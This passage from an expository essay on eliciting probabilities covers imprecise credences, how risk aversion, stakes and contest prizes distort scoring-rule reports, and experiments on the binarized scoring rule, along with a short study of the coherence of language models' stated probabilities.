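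Norton replies that requiring a measure to accommodate probabilities ends up excluding every other kind of credence, so anyone open to other kinds should reject the requirement. He seems right about the logic, but the argument isn't empty. "Every coherent credence is sometimes reasonable" is a weaker claim than "only coherent credences are ever reasonable", and many people would accept the first before considering the second. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler identify a further gap in Joyce's argument, which supports a proper score but not a strictly proper one. A flat score, which is the same for every credence, is proper, and under it no credence dominates any other.

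A payer doesn't need to settle this dispute. Even if Joyce is right that an agent with incoherent credences ought to change them, the agent may not have done so when the payer asks.

### Credences that are ranges

An agent may also lack a single credence because its evidence supports only a range. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler describe an urn with ten balls. Someone has seen that three are red but knows nothing about the other seven. The chance of drawing red is at least 0.3, and many philosophers, including Joyce, hold that nothing justifies a more exact number. They call such a credence imprecise and represent it by a set of probabilities, often an interval.

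Suppose a forecaster's credence in rain is "between 0.4 and 0.7" and she must report a single number, which is scored with the Brier score. For each probability in the range, the best report is that probability, so the score gives her a reason to stay within the range but not to choose any particular point in it. Her choice depends on how she decides under uncertainty. A cautious forecaster might pick the report whose worst expected loss over the range is smallest, a rule called Γ-maximin. She then reports 0.5, where the expected loss is 0.25 for every probability in the range, while a report of 0.55 could have an expected loss as high as 0.2625. A cautious forecaster with a range from 0 to 1 also reports 0.5, as does someone with a precise credence of 0.5.

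The payer could ask for the whole range instead. In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane prove that no real-valued score for lower and upper probabilities is strictly proper. For continuous scores, this can be shown by moving the range's endpoints one at a time, from 0.4–0.7 to 0.4–0.8, then to 0.5–0.8, 0.5–0.7 and back to 0.4–0.7. The score each range would receive if it rained changes continuously along this path and returns to its starting value, so two different ranges on the path must get the same score if it rains. If it stays dry, one of these two ranges scores at least as well as the other. A forecaster who holds the second range can therefore report the first without scoring worse, whatever the weather.

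The problem does not arise for a single probability because it can only increase or decrease. A range has two endpoints that can change independently, and one number cannot represent both.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler generalise the result to show that six assumptions of accuracy-based philosophy are inconsistent once credences may be imprecise. They consider dropping continuity, but because the round trip can be arbitrarily small, the score would then have to jump almost everywhere. Joyce would give up the assumption that inaccuracy is always a number, because if the credence is indeterminate, its distance from the truth may be indeterminate too. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler think this damages a programme built on measuring accuracy. Joyce's proposal is also of little use to anyone who pays scores in money, since the payment must be a definite amount.

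They propose instead to give up strict immodesty, the requirement that a rational agent regard only its own credence as rational. Their "mild" version requires the agent to regard its own credence as rational but allows it to regard others as rational too. They add some modest constraints, for example that including less accurate values in a range cannot make the range more accurate. Every measure that satisfies all their conditions scores a range exactly as it scores some single number within it. One such measure uses the midpoint, so "between 0.4 and 0.7" gets the same score as 0.55.

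The proof draws on a result by Miriam Schoenfield, who argues that accuracy never gives anyone a reason to prefer an imprecise credence to a precise one. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler agree, and say that the case for ranges rests on the quality of evidence. Someone who has flipped a coin many times and someone who has never seen it flipped may both favor neither heads nor tails, but the first knows more about the coin. A midpoint score gives both the same number, so, as Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler acknowledge, an experimenter can't use it to find out which credence an agent has. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) starts from the same impossibility theorems and still describes the lack of suitable scoring rules as the obstacle to eliciting ranges.

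### Testing a decision model for coherence

The coherence of a machine's stated probabilities can partly be measured directly. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a closed model that answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with a probability instead of text. Its developer, TypeSafe, describes its training as reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. Li and colleagues used 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. For each label, they asked whether it applied and, in a separate request, whether it did not. This gave 480 pairs of answers, and the two probabilities in each pair should sum to 1. They put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, and read its probabilities both from the chance that its first token was "yes" and from the confidence it wrote out.

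| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, verbalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum | 1.054 | 0.736 | 1.054 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Jev came closest to coherence, but its errors were about five times as large as random variation between repeated requests would produce. When Li and colleagues asked about the three labels one at a time, Jev's probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Its probabilities on multiple-choice questions always summed to 1, but they differed from its yes-or-no answers about the same label by 0.09 on average.

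The study is a small preprint with one wording for each kind of question, so sensitivity to phrasing may explain part of the incoherence. The two readings of Qwen also erred in opposite directions, which makes it hard to attribute either error to a credence inside the model. To find out which number, if any, a model relies on, researchers would have to compare its reports with its decisions. A payer or developer who needs one probability from such a model has to choose a question format, and that choice can change the answer by more than most forecasters would deliberately shade a report. The Brier score gives little incentive to remove the discrepancy, because a pair of reports whose sum misses 1 by 0.064 loses about 0.002 more than the nearest coherent pair.

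## Agents who do not value the score in proportion

A forecaster with a single coherent credence may still do better by misreporting it if an extra dollar is worth more to her when she has little. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.8 and she will be paid $100 times 1 − (r − y)², where r is her reported probability of rain and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. This is a version of the Brier score under which she never owes money. If she reports 0.8, she gets $96 if it rains and $36 if it stays dry, an average of $84 by her credence. If she reports 0.7, she gets $91 or $51, an average of $83. Someone who dislikes risk may accept an average payment $1 lower to raise the worse payment by $15.

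Economists describe how an agent values payments with a utility function u, where u(x) is the value to her of a payment x. She is risk neutral if u is a straight line, risk averse if it flattens as x grows, and risk seeking if it steepens. Under expected-utility theory, she chooses the report with the highest average u(x), weighted by her credence. The proofs of propriety assume that she maximises the average of x itself, which is equivalent only if she is risk neutral.

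### How a curved utility moves the report

Measure payments in units of $100, and let x₁ = 1 − (1 − r)² be the payment if it rains and x₀ = 1 − r² the payment if it doesn't. She maximises p·u(x₁) + (1 − p)·u(x₀). Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero and rearranging gives

r/(1 − r) = [p/(1 − p)] × [u′(x₁)/u′(x₀)].

The left side is the odds she reports, and the first factor on the right is the odds she believes. The second factor is the ratio of the value of a little more money when it rains to its value when it stays dry. For a risk-neutral agent this ratio is 1, so she reports her credence. If a risk-averse agent thinks rain is likely, her report pays her more in rain than in dry weather, so extra money is worth less to her in rain. The ratio is then below 1, and she reports a lower probability of rain than she believes.

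With u(x) = √x and a credence of 0.8, the equation becomes r³(2 − r) = 16(1 − r)³(1 + r), whose solution is r ≈ 0.737. This report lowers her average pay by 40 cents compared with an honest one, but she values the gamble as much as a certain $82.27, up from $81.69 with the honest report. If a developer trained a model to maximize the average square root of this payment, the model's optimal stated confidence would shift in the same way.

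A risk-seeking agent with u(x) = x² does best to report 3p − 1, or 0 if that is negative and 1 if it exceeds 1.

| Credence | Best report, u(x) = √x | Best report, u(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 1 |

Winkler and Murphy found the same directions in 1970. They showed that, for some specific utility functions, risk-averse agents give reports close to uniform under the quadratic rule and risk-seeking agents give very sharp ones (recounted in Carvalho 2015, *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*). The distortion from risk-seeking can be worse for the payer. If he knows that the agent's utility is √x, he can work back from a report of 0.74 to a credence of 0.8, but from the risk-seeking agent's report of 1 he can infer only that her credence is at least two thirds.

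The equation for the odds holds for every smooth, strictly proper rule because the weight m(r), which sets the size of the bets, cancels out. Risk aversion therefore pulls reports towards the report that would give the same score in both outcomes. This report is 0.5 for the Brier score and 0 for the asymmetric rule built from G(p) = p³. A bonus for rainy days doesn't change the report when utility is linear, but it does when the agent is risk-averse. A stake in the event can also move a risk-averse agent's report.

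In *Dual Scoring*, Chambers, Healy and Lambert prove that an agent has exactly one best report under a continuous, strictly proper rule, even if she has no probabilities. They assume that she prefers more money, that her preferences are continuous, and that mixing two sets of payments never gives her something worse than both. These assumptions cover risk-averse agents but not risk-seeking ones.

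To find the agent's best report, take any probability q and suppose she may choose any pair of payments whose expected value at q is at most G(q), the expected score of an honest report. These pairs include every pair that the scoring rule offers, because no report has a higher expected score at q than the honest one. So at every q she can do at least as well as she can under the rule. Her best report is the q at which the best pair she may choose is worth least to her, since at that q the rule already offers that pair.

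The result is especially simple for an agent with u(x) = −e^(−αx), whose aversion to a given gamble doesn't depend on her wealth. If her credence is p, her best report is the q that minimises

G(q) + (1/α) × {q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]}.

For the Brier score, G is lowest at 0.5, while the second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is lowest at p. The report therefore falls between 0.5 and p, and moves closer to 0.5 as α increases. At a credence of 0.8 and with payments between 0 and 1, she reports 0.79 if α is 0.1, 0.72 if α is 1 and 0.56 if α is 10. The theorem also explains why the cautious forecaster with a range from 0.4 to 0.7 reports 0.5, the point in her range where G is lowest.

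### Smaller payments and tailored payments

Keeping payments small can make the curvature of an agent's utility function matter less, but not always. Frank Ramsey suggested this remedy in 1926, and Savage thought linear utility a tolerable assumption for moderate sums. An agent who values each payment at its square root reports 0.74 whether the most she can earn is $1 or $100. If she instead adds a payment of at most $1 to $10 she already has, and values the total at its square root, she reports about 0.796.

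*A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014), a survey of elicitation methods, describes a proof by Armantier and Treich that small stakes reduce the bias only if relative risk aversion increases with the amount of money. Relative risk aversion is roughly the aversion to gambling a fixed share of one's money. If it decreases with the amount, smaller stakes make the bias worse. Armantier and Treich's experiment found smaller biases at low payoffs, but other researchers have found substantial risk aversion even at low payoffs. Chambers and colleagues prove that a payer who knows an upper limit on the agent's risk aversion can design a rule that keeps misreports as small as he likes. For the agent with constant α, he can do this by shrinking the payment. Dividing it by 100 moves the report of the agent with α = 10 from 0.56 to 0.79, but it also makes the incentive much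 weaker.

If the payer knows the agent's utility function, he can correct for it by paying the amount whose utility equals the score. An agent with square-root utility, for example, receives the square of 1 − (r − y)². Winkler proposed this method in 1969. In an example from Carvalho, the agent's utility is the logarithm of her payment, so the tailored logarithmic score pays her the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. This is the linear score, which would lead a risk-neutral forecaster to report certainty.

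A payer rarely knows the agent's utility function u. Schlag and colleagues report that, without knowing it, the payer has no rule with fixed money payments that is truthful for every agent. For smooth rules, this follows from the equation for the odds. An honest report is best for every u only if u′(x₁) equals u′(x₀) for every u, which requires the payments x₁ and x₀ to be equal. The payment then doesn't depend on the weather, so the agent reports whichever number pays most.

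### Paying in chances of a prize

A payer can avoid the problem by varying the chance of a payment instead of its size. Schlag and colleagues trace the idea to a 1961 paper by Cedric Smith, who said he had adapted it from Savage, while Savage credited Smith.

Suppose that the prize is $8. The agent reports r, the payer observes the weather, and she then wins the prize with probability 1 − (r − y)². Her utility can take only two values, u(8) and u(0), so her expected utility is

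u(0) + [u(8) − u(0)] × (her overall chance of winning).

The shape of u between the two amounts no longer matters. As long as she prefers $8 to nothing, she wants to maximise her overall chance of winning the $8, p·x₁ + (1 − p)·x₀. This chance equals the expected Brier score plus a constant, so an honest report maximises it. At a credence of 0.8, an honest report gives her a 96% chance if it rains and a 36% chance if it doesn't, or 84% overall.

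The method gets its usual name from Hossain and Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013). In their version, the payer draws a random number and awards the prize if the prediction error, here (r − y)², is smaller than that number. Any bounded proper score can replace the Brier score once the payer rescales it to run from 0 to 1. This excludes the logarithmic score, because its losses are unbounded.

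An older mechanism, which Allen described in 1987 and Karni in 2009, asks the agent for the probability r at which she would be indifferent between winning the prize if it rains and winning it with known probability r. Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, defines a person's belief by this indifference. After she reports r, the payer draws a number q at random between 0 and 1. If q is above r, she plays a lottery that wins the prize with probability q. Otherwise, she wins it if it rains. If her credence is 0.8 and she reports 0.7, she will sometimes get a lottery with a 75% chance when she could have had the bet on rain. If she reports 0.9, she will sometimes get the bet on rain when she could have had a lottery with an 85% chance.

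When q is uniform, the second method gives the agent a winning chance of 1 − (1 − r)²/2 if it rains and (1 − r²)/2 if it doesn't. This is half the Brier score plus an amount that depends only on the weather, so the incentive for honesty is half as strong as under the binarized rule with the same prize. Economists call the second method a Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, after a similar procedure for finding out what someone would pay for an item.

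### Correcting the report afterwards

A payer can also keep the scoring rule and correct the distorted reports afterward. Schlag and colleagues describe a method for this that Offerman and others published in 2009. The experimenter first asks for reports on events with known probabilities, such as throws of two ten-sided dice, and plots report against probability. If a subject reports 0.74 when the known probability is 0.8, her later report of 0.74 for an event of unknown probability is taken to mean a credence of 0.8. The method doesn't need a formula for her utility, but it requires many extra questions, so it makes most sense when the experimenter wants to learn many of the same person's beliefs. It also assumes that she treats known and unknown probabilities alike, which people who dislike unknown odds may not do.

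Many subjects reported 0.5 for a range of intermediate probabilities, so the experimenter can't tell which credence a report of 0.5 reflects.

Smooth risk aversion doesn't produce such a flat stretch, but probability weighting does. In rank-dependent utility theory, an agent facing two possible payments gives the larger one a weight w(P), where P is its probability, and gives the smaller one the remaining weight. A common form, due to Tversky and Kahneman, is

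w(P) = P^γ / [P^γ + (1 − P)^γ]^(1/γ),

which overweights small probabilities and underweights moderate and large ones when γ is below 1. Carvalho proves that even if the payer has tailored a proper score to such an agent's utility, the agent reports these decision weights instead of credences. With γ = 0.6, w(0.8) is about 0.60, so an agent who believes 0.8 reports 0.60.

An agent with a credence of 0.6 reports exactly 0.5, as it would for any credence between about 0.34 and 0.66. Above one half, the larger payment comes on rainy days, and the agent gives rain a weight of w(0.6) = 0.47, so it prefers a lower report. Below one half, the larger payment comes on dry days, and the agent underweights dry weather instead, so it prefers a higher report. Schlag and colleagues credit Kothiyal and others with explaining the bunching at 0.5 by this reversal. They also describe an alternative explanation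 by Offerman and Palley, which is loss aversion. Offerman and Palley designed a quadratic rule that gives less weight to payments that feel like losses, and subjects paid by this rule in their experiment reproduced the known probabilities correctly.

Carvalho shows how a payer who has measured the weights can invert them to recover the credence, though this cannot distinguish between the credences that all lead to a report of 0.5. The binarized rule needs no such correction if the agent first calculates the overall chance of winning and then distorts that, because w always increases and so the highest chance is still the best one. However, the agent must combine a chance of rain with two chances of a prize, and experiments suggest that the method has problems at this step.

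### What subjects do when they see the incentives

Hossain and Okui found that the binarized rule did better than the quadratic rule in their own experiments, and it soon became the preferred method in experimental economics. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether its incentives make people honest. To know the participants' credences, they told them the probabilities. In each of ten rounds, students at the University of Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the chance (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%) that the computer had picked the red one. The students then stated the probability that it was red, with $8 as the prize. The researchers counted any answer other than the given chance as a false report.

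About 60 students took part in each version. All of them learned that an accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. The versions differed in what else they learned about the incentives:

- "Information" showed the chance of winning under each urn for every guess the student considered.
- "Calculator" added a tool that worked out the overall chance of winning.
- "No information" gave no figures except the size of the prize.
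- "Description" explained the procedure for awarding the prize without giving any chances.

| Version | False reports, all rounds | False reports, given chance 50% | False reports, other chances | Moved towards 50%, other chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| No information | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |
| Description | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% |

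Showing students the incentives roughly doubled the rate of false reports. Only 15% of the students with full information reported the chance they were given in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those without it. False reports under full information were off by 0.167 on average, which is too much to be slips of the slider.

Measured risk attitudes did not predict who misreported. This fits the theory, in which the binarized rule removes the effect of risk aversion, but it does not explain the misreports. Some students wrote that they stayed at 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn was chosen. When the given chance is 80%, reporting 50% lowers their overall chance of winning by nine percentage points. Reporting 70% rather than 80% lowers it by only one point, or eight cents of expected prize money, and raises the chance of winning under the blue urn from 36% to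 51%. A student might make that trade because she misjudges the overall chance, or because she dislikes a poor chance under either urn.

The calculator helps to separate these explanations. It removed the pull towards the centre, but false reports remained common. Danz and colleagues used the rates for chances other than 50% to attribute roughly 38% of the false reports to the task itself, 25% to failures to combine the lotteries, and 37% to something else about the incentives. The split is rough because some students may not have used the calculator well.

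In another version, students began without figures and saw after each round what chance of winning their guesses had earned. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. For chances other than 50%, the share of reports that moved towards the nearer end of the scale rose from 15.4% to 27.5%, while the share that moved towards the centre rose only from 3.1% to 8.7%. This breakdown doesn't support Danz and colleagues' interpretation of the rise as growing bias towards the centre. The results are better evidence that learning the incentives makes people less truthful than that it moves their reports towards the centre.

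Repeating a number one has just read is an odd test of honesty, and students without figures may have done it by default. Two further results partly address this concern. In the first, students had to form a new probability themselves after seeing balls drawn from the chosen urn. When the correct answer was moderately far from 50%, those with full information answered exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for those without. Danz and colleagues also repeated an older experiment on competition, in which people estimate their chance of having come first among four in an arithmetic contest. Women's estimates were 15 percentage points below those of men with the same performance when participants had no figures, but only 4 points below, a gap statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they had them. This result is suggestive at best, because the groups had only 74 and 68 people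 and the standard error of the difference between the two gaps is about 8 points by a rough calculation.

In the most direct test, Danz and colleagues offered 162 people the menu of lottery pairs that underlies the binarized rule and told them the chance, 20% or 30%, that the red ticket would count. Most failed to pick the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. At 20%, about half chose a pair towards the centre. Participants had no belief to report and no question about probability to misunderstand, so the menu itself seems to be a large part of the problem.

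### Later evidence

Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. A reanalysis can catch errors in the original analysis, but it can't show that new subjects would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned to collect new data from 140 people at a conference but got data from only eight.

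Online experiments provide more informative evidence. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared the binarized rule and the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism with asking people for their beliefs without rewarding accuracy. Both mechanisms took more time and effort than unrewarded questions. Both also reduced accuracy, but the binarized rule did so by more, and its errors were systematically larger. Skill with probabilities reduced errors under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism but not under the binarized rule, so the binarized rule's poor results are harder to attribute to a few subjects who can't do the arithmetic. An earlier online comparison, *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (Burdea and Woon), found no difference in average accuracy between the two mechanisms and a flat fee, so the size of the harm probably varies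 with the setting.

Danz and colleagues propose that a mechanism should meet two conditions in practice as well as being truthful in theory. Information about the incentives should make people more truthful, and most people who choose directly from the menu of payments should pick the one that is best in theory. They call this behavioural incentive compatibility. The binarized rule fails both conditions. The ordinary quadratic rule fails at least the first, since 39.2% of reports were false when subjects saw the incentives, compared with 25.6% when they didn't. Under the quadratic rule too, measured risk aversion did not predict who misreported, so a curved utility function may explain less of the shift towards 0.5 than economists once assumed. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that the most popular ways of eliciting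 beliefs discourage truthful reports.

These results are consistent with the theorem. The binarized rule satisfies the premise about utility by design, and the experiments count against a different premise, that the agent chooses the report with the highest expected score. Nobody in these experiments had anything to gain from lying. Unpaid questions work well in such settings, but they do not protect against a forecaster who wants to mislead, and some earlier studies did find that rewarding accuracy improved reports. Danz and colleagues found that hiding the figures produced better data, but a payer who does this relies on subjects to believe his assurance that honesty pays.

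Danz and colleagues suggest that a payer ask only which of two outcomes is more likely and award a prize if the answer proves correct (the zero-one score). Anyone who wants the prize should name the outcome she thinks more likely, whatever her attitude to risk. If her credence in that outcome is 0.8, naming the other one cuts her chance of winning from 80% to 20%. Under the binarized rule, reporting 0.7 at the same credence cuts it only from 84% to 83%. The simpler question therefore gives her a much stronger reason to answer honestly, though the payer learns less from her answer.

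## Stakes in the event, prizes and reputation

In the examples so far, the weather has mattered to the forecaster only through her score, but a farmer whose crops need rain also cares about the weather itself. Suppose she will have $200,000 if it rains and $100,000 if it stays dry, and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth. Her credence in rain is 0.5, and a payer offers her 1 − (r − y)² dollars for a forecast. She does best to report about one third.

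Kadane and Winkler (1988), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, studied how stakes like hers affect a report. Let W₁ be the agent's wealth if the event happens and W₀ her wealth if it doesn't. When the score payments are small compared with both, the equation for the reported odds has her wealth in place of the payments:

r/(1 − r) = [p/(1 − p)] × [u′(W₁)/u′(W₀)].

With logarithmic utility, the value of an extra dollar is 1/W, so a dollar is worth half as much to the farmer in rain as in dry weather. This halves the odds she reports for rain, from the 1 to 1 of her credence to 1 to 2, which is a probability of one third. An honest report would pay her 75 cents in either weather. Reporting one third pays her 56 cents if it rains and 89 cents if it doesn't, so she gives up about 3 cents on average to get more money in dry weather, when she will be poorer.

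A risk-neutral farmer with the same crops reports 0.5, because her report doesn't affect what she expects to earn from the harvest and a dollar is worth the same to her whatever the weather. A curved utility function alone barely matters when the payments are small compared with the agent's wealth, so the distortion comes from combining curved utility with a stake in the event.

De Finetti had argued that a payer can ignore the curvature of an agent's utility if the payments are small, an assumption he called the hypothesis of rigidity. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, reply that the agent's wealth, apart from the payments, must also be independent of the event. This condition still applies when the payment is a chance of a prize. An $8 prize would add about twice as much utility for the farmer in dry weather as in rain, so under the binarized rule she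 again reports about one third.

A payer who knew her wealth and her utility function could recover her credence by doubling the odds she reported. Without that knowledge, he can't distinguish her from a neighbour who has no crops and a credence of one third in rain.

### Larger payments and bonuses in an experiment

*Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010 working paper, published in a journal in 2013) tested the effect of stakes on 301 current and former university students in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. Each subject judged 30 events defined by the roll of two ten-sided dice, with probabilities from 3% to 90%. For each event, the subject chose a row from a table of payments. The rows followed the quadratic rule, so each corresponded to a reported probability, although the instructions did not mention probability. At the end, the experimenter drew one event, rolled the dice and paid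 everyone for that event.

There were seven groups of 41 to 48 people. The control group could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9. The others differed from it in one respect each:

- One group could earn ten times as much, which at best was slightly more than a new graduate's monthly salary. Another saw the same large amounts but received a flat 3,000 francs.
- Two groups received a bonus if the event happened, of 2,000 francs ("low stake") or 8,000 francs ("high stake").
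- Two groups received 2,000 francs and could bet any part of it on the event, to get back twice or four times the amount they bet if it happened.

Armantier and Treich fitted a curve to each group's reports. The table uses the ten events with the simplest probabilities. It shows the probability at which reports change from too high to too low, the slope of the curve at that point (honest reports would have a slope of 1), and the reports the curve implies for two probabilities.

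| Group | Crossing point | Slope | Report at 20% | Report at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Tenfold pay | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Hypothetical pay | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Low stake | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| High stake | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Bet that doubles | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Bet that quadruples | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

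The stakes lowered reports of likely events, but by less than the theory predicts for risk-averse people. With the low stake, a risk-averse subject should report honestly at 25%, because an honest report brings her 3,750 francs whether or not the event happens. With the high stake, she is richer if the event happens, whatever she reports, so she should understate every probability. But both groups overstated small probabilities, and by slightly more than the control group did.

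The group with tenfold pay had by far the largest distortion, a sign of increasing relative risk aversion. Subjects with hypothetical pay came closest to the true probabilities on average, but their reports were noisier. They put neighbouring events in the wrong order about 1.7 times in the ten simple events, compared with 1.1 times in the control group. Armantier and Treich conclude that unrewarded questions may be preferable for someone who prefers noise to bias.

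### When the agent can also bet

The opportunity to bet can be worse for the payer than a fixed stake. Suppose the agent can bet on rain at odds of k to 1, so that each dollar wins k dollars if it rains and is lost if it doesn't. She now has two ways to move money from dry days to rainy ones: she can bet more, or she can raise her report. A small increase in a report of r gains her money in rain and loses her money in dry weather in the ratio (1 − r) to r. If that ratio is better than k to 1, she should raise her report and bet less, which leaves her with the same amount in dry weather and more in rain. If it is worse, she should do the opposite. She stops only when the two ratios are equal, at

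r = 1/(1 + k).

Her credence determines how much she bets but does not appear in this formula, so her report stays the same as long as she bets some but not all of her money. She reports 0.5 for a bet that doubles her money (k = 1) and 0.25 for one that quadruples it (k = 3).

Suppose that a risk-averse farmer can freely buy or sell contracts that pay $1 if it rains, at 40 cents each. She reports 0.4 whether her credence is 0.5 or 0.7, so the payer learns only the market price, which he could have looked up. Kadane and Winkler (1988) also found particularly extreme results in an example with a market at equilibrium.

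Armantier and Treich's subjects did not follow the formula exactly. Their reports rose with the probability, but less steeply than the control group's. They bet something on unlikely events and held something back on likely ones. But the more they bet on an event, the more they tended to misstate its probability, which suggests that they used the score partly as insurance against losing the bet.

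In a laboratory, the experimenter can try to separate the forecast from the stake by paying subjects at random for either their forecast or their other decision, so that they can't use one to hedge the other. In a game, a subject can play against one partner and forecast the behaviour of a second. Armantier and Treich describe these methods as promising but mostly unproven. Outside the laboratory, the payer usually can't see what the agent owns, and the agent's stake in a stock market or a flood may be far larger than any payment for a forecast. Even an agent with no stake when she reports may look for a hedge afterwards. Armantier and Treich cite a 1995 proof by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra that unbiased elicitation is impossible when the experimenter can't observe the stakes, even if he knows the agent's utility function and can run several experiments.

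### Choices that fit more than one credence

The farmer values the same wealth equally in any weather. Sometimes, though, the event changes how much the agent values money, and economists call such utility state-dependent. A patient who may lose his sight might value an extra dollar more if he went blind, because he would need to pay for help, or less, because there would be fewer things he enjoyed buying.

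Two patients with the same wealth might each lose their sight. The first has a credence of 1/2 that he will, and money at every level of wealth would be worth half as much to him if he did. The second has a credence of 1/3, and money would be worth the same to him either way. Each patient weighs a payment by multiplying its value in each outcome by his credence in that outcome, so the first gives blindness half the weight of sight. The second does too, because his credence in blindness is half his credence in keeping his sight. They therefore accept the same bets, buy the same insurance and report 1/3 under the Brier score, so no payment scheme based on their choices can distinguish them.

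Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane developed this problem in 1990. Once utility may depend on the event, many pairs of a credence and a utility function explain the same choices equally well. Assuming that money is worth the same in every outcome picks out a single pair and gives both patients a credence of one third. The first patient would disagree. Someone who defines credence by choices alone has to say he is mistaken or conclude that there is no fact about what his credence is. If credence is instead a state of mind that helps produce choices, the first patient can be right about his own credence, but a payer can't learn it from a score.

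The strength of a patient's new evidence is easier to elicit than his credence. Suppose an eye test gives a result that is four times as likely if he is going to lose his sight as if he isn't. By Bayes's rule, the first patient's credence odds rise from 1 to 4 and the second patient's from 1/2 to 2. Both patients' reported odds rise from 1/2 to 2, which is a probability of two thirds. The unknown value of money multiplies the reported odds by the same factor before and after the test, so the ratio of the two reported odds shows how strong the evidence was.

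The economist Robin Hanson uses this fact in a proposal for eliciting what he calls objective probabilities, which come from updating a known common prior on the agent's information. Before the agents receive any information, they play an insurance game. If they are Bayesians and play its equilibrium, they afterwards treat payments in lottery tickets as if they had the common prior and no stake in the event. A proper scoring rule paid in lottery tickets then elicits the updated prior. With a common prior of 0.3 and the eye test above, both patients would report 0.63, although their credences after the test are 0.8 and 0.67. The payer learns the patients' information from these reports but not their credences, and he has to have them play the insurance game before they receive any information.

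### Prizes for the best forecaster

A prize for the best score gives a forecaster a reason to misreport, even if she is risk-neutral and has no stake in the weather. Suppose that two forecasters share a credence of 0.6 in rain, the one with the better Brier score wins a prize, and a coin toss settles ties. If one reports 0.6, the other can report the same and win half the time. If she instead reports 0.61, or even 1, she wins whenever it rains, which has a probability of 0.6.

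He can reason the same way and report 0.62. If either of them reports less than 1, the other does best to report a higher number, so the only equilibrium is for both to report 1. The payer then learns no more than he would from the linear score.

Suppose she thinks her rival is equally likely to report any number from 0 to 1, whether or not it rains. A report of r then beats his with probability r if it rains and 1 − r if it doesn't. If her credence in rain is p, her chance of winning is pr + (1 − p)(1 − r), which is also her expected linear score.

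Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, studied forecasters who care about both a proper score and beating a rival. They found that such a forecaster should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. For example, let a risk-neutral forecaster receive $100 times her Brier score, plus a bonus of B dollars if she beats the unpredictable rival above. Her best report is

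r = p + (B/200)(2p − 1),

or the nearer end of the scale if this falls outside it. At a credence of 0.7, a bonus of $20 moves her report to 0.74, one of $50 moves it to 0.80, and one of $150 moves it to 1. Even a tiny bonus has some effect, because a slight exaggeration costs her almost nothing in expected score.

Lichtendahl and Winkler point out that this can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident. A decision maker who understands the forecasters' motives can correct for the exaggeration and recover calibrated probabilities, unless the reports have reached 0 or 1. They also designed strictly proper joint scoring rules, based on the idea of sharing a business, that make cooperation worthwhile.

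With more than two forecasters, differing from the others can matter more than being extreme in the likelier direction. Suppose ten forecasters share a credence of 0.6. If six of them report 1 and four report 0, each has a 10% chance of the prize, and anyone who changes sides or reports a number in between lowers her chance. No report is honest, but the average report is still 0.6. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, cite a related result by Lichtendahl and others that, in one model of shared and private information, a simple average is more accurate when forecasters report strategically than when they report honestly. They reply that better methods of combining forecasts beat simple averages in practice and can take advantage of honest reports.

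They also give a real example from Kaggle, a company that runs machine-learning contests, including one each year on the American college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, whose model won in 2017, explained that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions. He then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five, where the prizes were. This strategy is bad for an organiser who wants good probabilities, because the winner submits forecasts that are less accurate than the best he could give and spends effort on predicting his rivals.

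### A contest that rewards honesty

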